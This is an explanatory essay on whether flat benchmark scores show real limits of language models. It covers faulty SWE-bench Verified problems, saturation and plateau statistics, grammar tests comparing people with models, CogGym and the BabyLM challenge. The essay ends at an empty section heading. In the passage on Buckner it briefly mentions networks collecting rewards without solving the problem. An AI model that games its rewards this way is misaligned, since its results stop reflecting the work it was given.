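OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which did not suggest a ceiling. But OpenAI later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of these problems were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faults raise scores because the tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the problems. Mathematics benchmarks have also contained errors. In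 June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them.

### How the faults hide each other

Tests that reject correct repairs lower the score and contamination raises it, so the score can stay flat while the models change substantially. Suppose 418 of the 500 problems are sound and 82 are faulty. One model solves 376 sound problems and passes 29 faulty ones because it has memorized details of the original repairs. Its successor, trained on a less contaminated corpus, solves 403 sound problems and passes only 2 faulty ones. Both score 81%, although the first fails on 42 sound problems and the second on only 15.

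If the 82 faulty problems had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%, just above the plateau at 81%. But in April 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five runs, against 80.8% for its earlier model Opus 4.6. Even if Mythos Preview solved every sound problem, it must also have passed about 50 of the faulty ones. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had assumed that the benchmark saturates well below 100% and had not been sure that such a score was possible.

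A model can pass a faulty problem by remembering the original repair, or by using the style of the surrounding code to guess what the original programmer would have done. The reviewers may also have judged some problems too harshly. To check for memorization, Anthropic used a Claude-based program to compare each repair with the original and estimate how likely the model was to have memorized it. Anthropic then removed every problem flagged for any of the models. At a strict setting, which removed 8–15% of the problems, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three versions of SWE-bench examined. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points, so most of it remained.

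Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the improvement. That is probably true of the improvement as a whole, but its check could easily miss memorization on a faulty problem, where a model may need to remember only the name of one function and can write the rest of the repair itself. Anthropic also acknowledges that its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems. The American mathematics olympiad of March 2026 provides more convincing evidence, because it took place after the model's training data ended. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%, though two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models.

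The plateau at 81% was therefore not a limit on what models could score. The total cannot show how far the higher score reflects better programming.

### Four causes of a flat score

Scores can stop rising because the test problems are faulty, the scores are already near the maximum, the models had too little inference compute, or the models have reached a limit. Critics mean only the last of these by a ceiling, so they have to rule out the other causes first.

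Experts can check for faulty items by rereading the problems that good models keep failing, as they did for OpenAI. In its audit of 138 such problems, reviewers found no serious fault in about 56, yet o3 often failed them. If later models kept failing those problems while improving on other tasks, that would be some evidence of a real limit, regardless of the total score.

A benchmark with no room left is saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require two things for saturation: the leading models have become statistically indistinguishable, and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark allows. If the scores are merely indistinguishable, they call it stagnation, which a better model may end. They measure how tightly the top scores cluster with the index

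S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²), where SE² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/√n

in which s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores and n is the number of problems. An index near 1 means that the top models differ by less than the uncertainty in their scores. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, and keeping the test questions private made little difference.

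Taking s₁ as 80.9% and s₅ as 79.6% for SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 gives an index of 0.99, which counts as very high saturation. Adding Mythos Preview at 93.9%, with the fifth-best model now at about 80%, lowers the index to about 0.14, which counts as low. A single release thus turned a saturated benchmark into one that separated models again. The index uses the best score so far as the top of the scale, so it could not have predicted this change. As Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, stagnation and saturation are hard to tell apart without a reliable estimate of the real maximum. Their formula is also cautious because it uses the square root of the number of problems, n, so 500 problems count as about 22. Using n itself would lower the first index from 0.99 to 0.77, which is still high.

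The way models reach their answers can provide some information even when a test is saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge compared pairs of solutions to easy problems, using only correct solutions. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how models would do on harder problems, with about a fifth of the error they would have had by assuming that every new model matched the previous average. But judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so the method missed the kind of change that forecasters would most want to detect.

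It is easier to check whether too little inference compute is holding a score down, because an evaluator can give the same model more compute and see whether the score changes. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores improved significantly. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic first measured 82% for Mythos Preview. The same model scored 92.1% with corrected tasks and time limits about four times as long, though the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

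The most systematic study of how token budgets affect scores is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budget, and let them submit answers repeatedly. Scores on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and an exam of expert knowledge kept rising well beyond the usual budgets, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. A fixed budget can therefore make progress between generations look smaller than it is. The gains were uneven, and on SWE-bench Pro, telling the model whether each submission had passed helped most. This feedback may help a model find its own mistakes, but on a faulty problem it would also help the model guess what the hidden tests require.

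Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, give a statistical definition of a plateau. They run a model on the same problems at two budgets, take the average gain d̄, and calculate a lower bound for the true gain:

C = d̄ − zσ√((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here σ is the uncertainty in the average gain, estimated by resampling the measured gains, and z is 1.64 for 95% confidence. The last factor corrects for testing only n of the N available problems. A step up in token budget counts as a gain if C is above zero, and the plateau begins where the last such step ends. They tested the open model Qwen3-235B on 189 of 1,909 search problems, with budgets from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. The first three steps counted as gains. For the last step, from 112,000 to 128,000, C was −0.045, so they put the start of the plateau at 112,000.

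Li and colleagues regard such plateaus as an inherent limitation, because summaries of earlier work and feedback from a stronger model did not remove them. McFadyen and colleagues found gains at budgets of millions of tokens, mostly with newer models, which suggests that the limitation does not hold for every model and every kind of task. The definition also has a problem, because a C below zero means that the experiment failed to confirm a gain, not that there was none. With few enough test problems, almost any gain would fail to register. Someone who claims a ceiling has to show that even the upper bound, d̄ plus the same margin, is too small to matter. The same calculation could compare successive generations of models at a fixed budget, which would bear more directly on learning from a corpus. But even a flat result on sound problems, with room for scores to rise and a generous budget,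 would show a limit only in the models tested so far.

### From 85% to 88%

Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 500 problems, or 10%, reject correct answers. A model that solves every sound problem and has no inside knowledge of the faulty ones should then score 90%, perhaps slightly more if it makes some lucky guesses. A rise from 85% to 88% can mean quite different things:

| Model | Sound problems passed (of 450) | Faulty problems passed (of 50) | Score |
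|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 425 | 0 | 85% |
| More capable successor | 440 | 0 | 88% |
| Successor that remembers more | 425 | 15 | 88% |

The more capable successor has cut its failures on sound problems from 25 to 10, removing 60% of the errors that any model could remove, although its score has risen only three points. The successor that has memorized more is no better at programming. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to check which 15 problems changed from fail to pass.

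The rise may also be due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several combinations of model and harness on SWE-bench Verified ten times each, changing nothing between runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was often about 1.5 points. If each model in the example had only one run, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and an equally good successor would appear at least three points better about 8% of the time. With five runs each, that would hardly ever happen. The models they tested scored much lower than 85%, so the noise may be smaller near the top of the scale.

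### Marcus's argument from MMLU

In April 2024, Marcus made an early argument based on flattening scores in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He plotted the results of OpenAI's models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 academic subjects. The score jumped from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but hardly rose from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, which came thirteen months later. He called this tentative evidence of diminishing returns.

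He also raised the main objection himself, which is that a model scoring 85% can't gain another 30 points. Statisticians call this restriction of range. He added that benchmarks are imperfect, that a perfect score might even suggest memorization, and that the practical maximum might be 95%. His "gut sense" was that models had not reached that maximum. But if the maximum is 95%, a model at 85% that halved the errors it could still correct would rise only to 90%, so the chart would flatten even if models kept improving at a steady rate.

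Marcus therefore looked for a test with more room for improvement and chose Connections, a *New York Times* word puzzle. He thought bright people could score over 90% on it, and models scored far lower. He again found a large gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and a modest one from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. This deals with the restriction of range and makes his case stronger than critics who consider only the MMLU chart would allow. But OpenAI had not disclosed whether GPT-4 Turbo took more training compute than GPT-4. Both charts show that OpenAI had released nothing much better in thirteen months, but they don't show that a larger model would have been no better. The Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising since then.

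Anthropic's 2026 results show how misleading such a chart can be. On a version of MMLU in 14 languages other than English, Anthropic measured 91.1% for Opus 4.6 and 92.7% for Mythos Preview, yet the newer model's score on the olympiad problems was more than double the older model's. Marcus could answer that a ceiling on pre-training would show in tests of knowledge before it showed in mathematics. MMLU scores are now too close to the maximum to settle that question. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across many subjects, are further from the maximum, and the score without tools rose from 40.0% to 56.8%. Those questions also require reasoning, so better recall may not account for all of the gain.

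## Nested sentences: one grammar test given to people and to models

Developers use benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified mainly to compare models with one another, but the claim that some ability is out of reach for models usually depends on showing that people have it and models don't. Such a comparison can mislead if the people and the models took the test under different conditions. For example, models scored below people on a grammar test in 2020 and again in 2021, but in 2023 another researcher pointed out that the people had practised and the models had not.

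### Two subjects and two verbs

The sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red" has one clause inside another. "Keys" is the subject of "are", and "man" is the subject of "holds". At "cabinet", a reader has to remember that "man" is singular, to match "holds", and that "keys" is plural, to match "are". Linguists call this nesting recursion. In the tradition of Noam Chomsky, it is a hallmark of human language because it lets a finite set of rules produce an unlimited number of sentences. Hierarchical structure was also on Marcus's 2018 list of things that deep learning has no natural way to handle.

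A language model can take the test without instructions. The researcher feeds it "The keys that the man near the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it gives to "holds" and "hold". The answer counts as correct if the right form gets the higher probability. A finer measure is

p(right form) / [p(right form) + p(wrong form)]

which is 0.5 when the model has no preference. A model that gives 3% to "holds" and 2% to "hold" scores 0.6, even though it considers some other word much more likely than either.

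Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, predicted which sentences should be hardest by looking inside neural networks. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that processes one word at a time and carries a running memory. Each had 1,300 internal units and was trained on 80 million tokens of Italian Wikipedia. Across 20 such networks, switching off the two most important units was enough on average to reduce subject-verb agreement to chance when a singular noun stood between a plural subject and its verb. A network that stores grammatical number in so few units should be able to track one subject over a distance, but not two at once. The team therefore predicted that it would fail on the inner verb of a nested sentence if a phrase separated that verb from its subject.

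They tested the prediction with four kinds of sentence. The table shows how the network and people did on the embedded verb, which comes second in the successive sentences and first in the nested ones. The nested results are for sentences whose two subjects differ in number.

| Design | Example, in translation | Network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-Successive | The son says that the boy loves … | almost no errors | few errors |
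| Long-Successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows … | almost no errors | few errors |
| Short-Nested | The son that the boy observes avoids … | many errors, but above chance | more errors |
| Long-Nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids … | below chance | more errors, just above chance |

A score below chance is more informative than a score at chance, because a network that guessed would get half the answers right. This network instead followed a wrong rule, making the inner verb agree with the outer subject in most of the hardest sentences.

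The people were 61 psychology students in Milan, all native Italian speakers. They too found the inner verb harder than the outer one, although the outer verb is further from its subject. On the hardest inner verb, they did only just better than chance (p = 0.028, meaning that guessing would produce a result this good about 3 times in 100). Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the network lacked genuine recursion, but allowed that the difference might be one of degree. The network could handle one long-distance link but not two, while people can handle two but would fail on three.

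They also argued that a shortage of text could not explain the failure. The network's corpus had more words than a child hears in three years, and networks trained on an artificial language with up to five levels of nesting still failed on deeper nesting.

### The same failure in larger models

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in English on four sizes of GPT-2, a transformer, which is the architecture that current language models use. When the inner verb came straight after its subject, the largest version made almost no errors. When the researchers added three words between them, such as "near the cabinet", all four sizes fell below chance on the inner verb in one condition. In that condition, the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural,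 as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", where both plural nouns match the wrong verb form, "hold". The study tested no people, so the title's comparison with humans relies on the students in Milan, who were tested in Italian.

Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that GPT-3 did no better than chance in the same condition, although it has more than a hundred times as many weights as the largest GPT-2. Lakretz's team concluded in a 2022 version of their study that transformers are fundamentally limited in handling long-range nesting. They were claiming that transformers could not acquire this ability, and the poor results from both GPT-2 and GPT-3 supported that claim.

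### Lampinen's re-test

In 2023 Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that the students and GPT-2 had not taken the same test. The students received instructions and 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and after every answer the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato…" ("Too bad…"). Each student saw 620 sentences, including practice. GPT-2 received only the beginning of a sentence, with nothing to indicate that anyone was testing its grammar.

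Lampinen gave the test to Chinchilla, the model DeepMind had built to check its scaling law, and placed several example sentences before each test sentence. *Language Models as Models of Language* reports that Chinchilla did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that the students, even after practice, were near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure, so they seem to have learned part of the skill during the experiment. People and models still differ, because students without much experience were close to guessing, while GPT-2 without examples was consistently wrong.

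Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so the examples in its prompt may not fully explain its success. But size alone is an unlikely explanation, since GPT-3 has more weights than Chinchilla and failed without examples. GPT-3 had learned from less text, which could also have contributed to its failure. Examples in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so Chinchilla must have acquired from its corpus either the skill itself or the ability to learn it from a handful of sentences. It had no reinforcement learning on grammar and no tools, so a critic cannot attribute its success to later additions, as a critic can with the mathematics scores of reasoning models. The result comes close to refuting the claim that transformers cannot handle such nesting.

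The examples may still have made the test easier. In all four of the Italian designs, the embedded verb agrees with the second noun. A model that picked up this pattern from the examples could get every embedded verb right without working out the structure. A few sentences like "The keys near the cabinet are red", where the verb does not agree with the second noun, would show whether a model was using this shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, report that models in Lampinen's study also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. That counts against a simple counting rule, if the examples were shallower than the test sentences. The students could also have learned the pattern, since they had hundreds of chances to notice it in sentences built from only 10 nouns, 19 verbs and 4 prepositions.

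### Asking for a verdict or comparing probabilities

Researchers also disagree about how a model should give its answer. Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked models to say yes or no to whether sentences were grammatical. Jennifer Hu and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that models assign to paired sentences, and judged the models more favourably.

The two methods can disagree about one and the same model. A language model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each word given the words before it, so the logarithm is a sum:

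log P(sentence) = Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A model assigns "Every child" the same probability in "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", so those terms cancel when the two sentences are compared. The difference depends only on the probabilities of "has" and "have", and of "studied" after each. The test uses a pair of sentences because the probability of one sentence alone is a poor measure of whether it is grammatical. Each added word lowers that probability, so a long correct sentence can easily be less probable than a short wrong one.

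To give a verdict, the model also has to understand the question, recognise that it is about grammar rather than sense or style, and connect its preference with the word "yes" or "no". A model that generally tends to answer "yes" would accept bad sentences even if it reliably gave them lower probabilities than good ones. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Michael Frank that compared the two approaches directly. In one, the prompt showed both sentences and asked the model to reply 1 or 2. In the other, the researchers read off the sentences' probabilities. Across model sizes and datasets, the second approach gave different and often better results. Hu and Frank concluded that asking for a verdict adds a demand unrelated to knowing the grammar.

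A critic can reply that this holds people and models to different standards. Nobody can directly measure the probabilities in a person's head, so people face the extra demand of stating a judgment. Choosing the better of two sentences is also easier than judging one by itself. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, and even the slightest preference for the correct sentence counts as knowledge. A model could prefer the correct sentence in every pair and still be unable to tell a user whether a given sentence is correct.

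Each method therefore tests a different claim. Probabilities are the right evidence for testing the claim that learning to predict a corpus cannot teach a network about agreement, because prediction is what the network learned to do. Only verdicts can test the claim that models cannot report what they have learned. Poor verdicts from a model with good probabilities would suggest that it needs different post-training, which is a much weaker finding than a ceiling on pre-training.

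### What counts as the human score

Any human baseline involves similar choices. The students in Milan were about 23 years old on average and took part for course credits. Professional linguists might have done better and a random sample of Italians worse. The students' task also differed from the network's. They read whole sentences, one word every half second, and had to report anything wrong. The researchers counted an error when a student missed a violation, so a student who called every sentence incorrect would have had a perfect score on this measure, although the researchers reported false alarms separately. The network instead had to choose between two verb forms, so its score for guessing was 50%.

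Researchers also have to decide whether to compare models with the average person or the best one. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, individual people agree with the official answers an estimated 88.6% of the time, and GPT-2 scored 81.5%. That is 18.5 points below a perfect score but only about 7 below a typical person. The best person's score can show that a task is possible, which was in doubt for many problems in SWE-bench Verified. The average is the fairer standard for judging the claim that models lack an ordinary human ability. The choice also affects how to interpret human scores on the ARC puzzles, which test unfamiliar tasks.

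Some benchmarks have no measured human score and rely on an answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morals and social situations. On average, people agreed with the answer key only 69.7% of the time. In one test of whether remarks are supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The key called the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, while people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. A model that scored 70% on these benchmarks would have matched the average participant, but anyone who assumed humans score 100% would have reported a large gap.

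Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, which means being right as often as people, from human-like performance, which means giving similar answers with similar mistakes and doubts. Claims about a ceiling are usually about human-level performance, so evidence that a model makes unusual mistakes supports them only if the model also makes more mistakes than people do.

### Three accounts of unfair comparison

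The psychologist Chaz Firestone made the general argument in 2020. As Ying and colleagues summarise it, people and machines may perform differently because of how each took the test, not because they differ in competence. Researchers therefore need to match the conditions before drawing conclusions, as Lampinen did. Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to do the same. An animal may fail to touch a mark on its face in front of a mirror because it doesn't care about the mark.

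In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for measuring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Critics say, for example, that neural networks are inscrutable and that they find ways to collect rewards without solving the problem. Buckner answers that both are true of people too, and he replies similarly to the complaint that networks need too much data. He leaves language out of the article but expects the same biases there, and the grammar test seems to support him. Saying only that people can handle nested sentences and models can't gives little hint that the people scored barely above chance.

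Millière and Rathkopf call one form of human-centred bias "auxiliary oversight", the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of the relevant competence. A failure may instead come from an extra demand of the task, as with the grammar verdicts, from too little computation, or from interference inside the network. Their example of too little computation is an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before it answers. It had to say what was too big when someone needed larger jars for making lamps out of glow sticks. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. In a case of interference, small transformers that had learned a general method for a kind of addition kept making mistakes until they lost the memorized answers that interfered with that method.

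The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model lacks a competence because it solves the problem differently from people. A network that had learned an unfamiliar but general method of addition could still add, whereas a table of memorized sums would fail on the first new one. By this standard, Lakretz's recurrent network falls short because its method failed when it had to keep track of a second subject, not because it tracked grammatical number with a few dedicated units.

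A serious objection to all this is that a defender could explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, but improving the conditions enough can amount to supplying the answer. In one disputed case they discuss, Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average people at completing analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the order of the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the new version adds an extra demand, counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run a program. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. People also have to keep track of positions in the shuffled alphabet.

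Millière and Rathkopf suggest checking whether the cause of the failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. If it lies elsewhere, the demand is auxiliary. This criterion is sensible, but applying it requires knowing how the model works inside, which researchers seldom do. An easier check, which uses only behaviour, is to give the same help to a system that certainly lacks the competence, such as a tiny model or one that has learned only to count nouns. If that system also passes, the help has changed the test. A defender who blames an auxiliary demand should also say in advance which change would remove it. Lampinen's explanation could have failed such a check, since Chinchilla might have kept making the same mistakes after reading the examples.

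### CogGym

The models in the Lakretz and Lampinen studies date from 2022 or earlier. In September 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues published *COGGYM*, a much broader comparison that tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They collected 258 experiments from 100 papers on common-sense reasoning, including how people assign blame, infer what others believe and predict how objects will move. To avoid the kind of mismatch that Lampinen found, they wrote each experiment as a single specification, and software used it to produce both the web page for people and the prompt for models. People and models therefore received closely matched instructions, materials and answer options.

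CogGym measures whether models are human-like. For each experiment, Wu and colleagues calculated the squared correlation (R²) between people's average answers and a model's. The best model reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with images and 0.43 with video. When they split the human participants into two groups and compared them, they got 0.93 for text, 0.95 for images and 0.92 for video, after correcting for the smaller groups. To check whether faulty data caused the gap, they repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62.

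The human figure is a demanding standard because it compares one crowd's average with another's. A single person would match the crowd less well, so an R² of 0.59 does not show that the best model is less typical than an ordinary participant. R² also ignores constant differences, so a model that rated everyone 20 points more blameworthy than people did would still get a perfect 1. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of answers. On text, the best model's distance from people was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 between groups of people.

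Low agreement could also mean that the models reason better than people. Wu and colleagues doubt this, since people averaged 79% correct and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73% in the 11 experiments that reported accuracy. But 11 experiments are too few to rule out a moderate difference in either direction. Most of the others have no correct answer, so they cannot show that models are less competent than people.

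The results do not look like a ceiling either. Among models with public weights, larger ones agreed better with people on text, images and video, though this agreement improved much more slowly than scores on tests of mathematics, science and coding. After the researchers allowed for size, newer models were significantly closer to people only on video. Wu and colleagues suggest that current training suits subjects in which a program can check the answer, which is rarely possible for a question about blame. If they are right, developers could speed up progress by rewarding models for matching human judgments. If that training failed, the failure would be better evidence of a limit than the present gap is.

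## Training on as much text as a child hears: the BabyLM challenge

People and models can also be compared by how much text each needs to learn. A learner that needs thousands of times more text than a child is probably learning in a different way, even if both reach the same score. In 2018, Marcus put this need for data first among his ten limits of deep learning.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz (*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, 2023) estimate that children hear at most about 10 million words a year, or 130 million by age 13. The language model Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 10,800 for each word a 13-year-old has heard. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, likewise puts the ratio at well over 10,000. Developers seldom publish figures for newer models, but Stanford HAI puts the training data of leading models at tens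 of trillions of tokens. At 30 trillion, the ratio would be about 230,000. For a four-year-old, who already speaks in mostly grammatical sentences, it would be at least 750,000. Tokens are a little shorter than words on average, so these ratios are somewhat too high, but not by enough to affect the comparison.

### Two claims about grammar

The gap matters to an old dispute in linguistics. The sentences a child hears are compatible with an unlimited number of grammars, yet children in the same community all learn much the same one. Noam Chomsky concluded that children must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

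People often confuse two claims about learners with no inborn knowledge of grammar. One is that they couldn't learn grammar from examples, however many they had. The other is that they couldn't learn it from the examples a child gets. Large models are evidence against the first claim. Nobody programmed rules of grammar into Chinchilla, yet it learned enough from text to handle Lakretz's nested sentences. But its success doesn't show whether 40 million words would have been enough. BabyLM can help answer that question.

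The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. He wrote that they succeed with a relatively unconstrained architecture, and that methods for training them on very small datasets will inevitably improve. Kodner and colleagues replied that the poverty of the stimulus was always about the data a child receives, whereas GPT-3 had needed 300 billion tokens. They also denied that neural networks are unconstrained. In one experiment they cite, Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni trained several kinds of network on a few examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a rule based on linear order. Transformers apparently learned the hierarchical rule and convolutional networks the linear one, so each design had a bias that did not come from the data.

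Kodner and colleagues' most general argument comes from the mathematical theory of learning. No algorithm can learn every computable pattern from arbitrary examples with a feasible amount of time and data, so a model that learned grammar from a child's input would have to favour some grammars over others from the start. They suggest that this bias would be some form of Universal Grammar, Chomsky's name for the inborn constraints on grammar.

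A fast learner does need a bias, but the bias need not be about grammar. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, define Universal Grammar as a set of constraints specific to language. The attention mechanism isn't specific to language, since developers also use it for images. If a plain transformer did learn grammar from a child's input, the result would support the view that learners are constrained, but count against the need for Universal Grammar in this sense. If the term covered every bias, no result could count against the theory.

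Kodner and colleagues add that equal performance doesn't imply an equal mechanism, since birds and aeroplanes both fly but do so differently. Mistakes can reveal such differences. Children apply a regular pattern to irregular verbs, as in "feeled", in some 5% to 10% of cases. They rarely apply an irregular pattern to a regular verb, as in "wang" for the past tense of "wing" (0.2% in English). Neural networks have repeatedly failed to reproduce this asymmetry, even when their overall accuracy was high. This is good evidence that the networks learn differently from children, but it isn't evidence of a limit on the accuracy they can reach.

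### The rules and the tests

*Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) announced BabyLM with one track limited to 10 million words of training text and another limited to 100 million. A ten-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words, and 10 million is about one year's worth. The organisers supply a corpus for each track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the larger corpus as containing 28.4 million words from transcripts of conversations with children, 25.5 million from children's books and 21.8 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest comes from Simple English Wikipedia and recorded adult dialogue. Entrants may use other texts instead if they stay within the word limit.

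The Chinchilla formula suggests how hard this is. For 100 million tokens, read once, the data term is 410.7/(10^8)^0.28, or about 2.4, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla's own corpus. Even an infinitely large model would have a predicted loss of about 4.05, so it would typically give the correct next token a probability of less than 2%, compared with Chinchilla's 14%. This is a rough extrapolation because Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to much larger corpora, but Epoch AI's refitted constants give almost the same loss.

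Entrants can do better by training on the same text repeatedly. The first two rounds didn't limit this, and in 2024 the entries that used more computing power tended to score higher. Since 2025, a model may process at most 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the larger one, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes through the corpus. Gul and colleagues explain that hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child and favour well-funded teams. A child hearing 10 million words a year would still need 100 years to hear a billion.

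The tests have changed from year to year. BLiMP, with its paired sentences, has been the main test of grammar. Others test whether a model can track which objects are in which box, apply common knowledge, or learn a language task after further training. Since 2025, organisers have also scored how human-like a model is. One such test uses surprisal, the model's loss on a single word, to predict how long people spend reading that word. If word length, frequency and similar factors explain a share R₀² of the variation in reading times, and adding surprisal raises that to R₁², the score is

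q = (R₁² − R₀²)/(1 − R₀²)

which is the share of the unexplained variation that the model accounts for. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, give the example of a rise from 20% to 24%, which earns 0.04/0.80, or 5%. Another test checks whether a model learns words in the same order as children.

### Who won

Bazin and colleagues list the leading models of the first two rounds. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third. The 2026 scores come from entrants' own papers and a public leaderboard, which does not decide the awards.

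| Year and track | Leading entry | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, both sizes | ELC-BERT | Each layer draws on all earlier layers |
| 2024, both sizes | GPT-BERT | Learns both to predict the next word and to fill gaps |
| 2025, 100 million words | Simple Diffusion (language tasks); CLASS-IT (human-likeness) | Diffusion training on masked text; further training on instructions |
| 2025, 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay (language tasks); MoEP (human-likeness) | Hides the words the model finds hardest; uses specialised subnetworks |
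| 2026, 10 million words | Qiushi Engine | Adds compact restatements and hides nearby clues |
| 2026, English, Dutch and Chinese | Qwenfant | Another model shortens and translates the text |

Changes to the architecture or the training objective have worked best in most years. Curriculum learning, which presents easier material first, has been among the most popular ideas, but ordering the data by hand has brought no consistent gain.

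Progress stalled in the larger track in 2025. The organisers had retrained several versions of GPT-BERT, the previous winner, under the new limit on repetition. One version scored 63.0 on language tasks, against 58.4 for Simple Diffusion, and another scored 26.5 on human-likeness, against 20.4 for CLASS-IT. However, only four teams entered that track, so these results are weak evidence of a plateau. In the smaller track, which nine teams entered, the winners beat the old methods narrowly on language tasks (58.3 to 57.3) and clearly on human-likeness (31.5 to 19.8).

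Qiushi Engine is an AI system built at Zhejiang University to carry out research automatically. On 8 September 2026, its best model led the smaller track with an overall score of 42.25, and the best model from another team had 41.80. Qiushi Engine's score can't be compared with MoEP's 2025 average of 42.3, because the tests had changed and language tasks counted for half of the average in 2025 and seven ninths in 2026.

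*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026), which entered the larger track, tested a bias of the kind that Kodner and colleagues expected small models to need. Ordinary attention passes on the features of an earlier word, but in this design some attention units instead pass on how two words are related, with a symbol marking where the information came from. The design draws partly on an experiment by Marcus, in which seven-month-old infants transferred a pattern such as ABA to new syllables. In controlled comparisons at 10 million words, the change improved BLiMP scores, with some of the largest gains on subject-verb agreement, but changing more units didn't help further. The best model for the larger track ranked sixth of 55. The bias concerns relations in general, so its success isn't evidence for an inborn grammar.

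Qwenfant's lead is harder to interpret because a larger model rewrote its training text. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) raised the average on the public tests from the organisers' 38.9 to 50.2, but the lead over the baseline shrank to 6.5 points when the hidden tests were included. More than half of the gain on the public tests came from joining short texts, some of them a single remark such as "Right", into passages of 512 words. The larger model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then shortened the passages and translated them. The word count covers only what the small model reads, although the larger model had been trained on far more text than any child hears. The method is legitimate and could be useful for languages with little text. It is weak evidence about what a child's data can teach, although parents also draw on years of language experience when they simplify what they say to their children.

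### What still separates the entries from children

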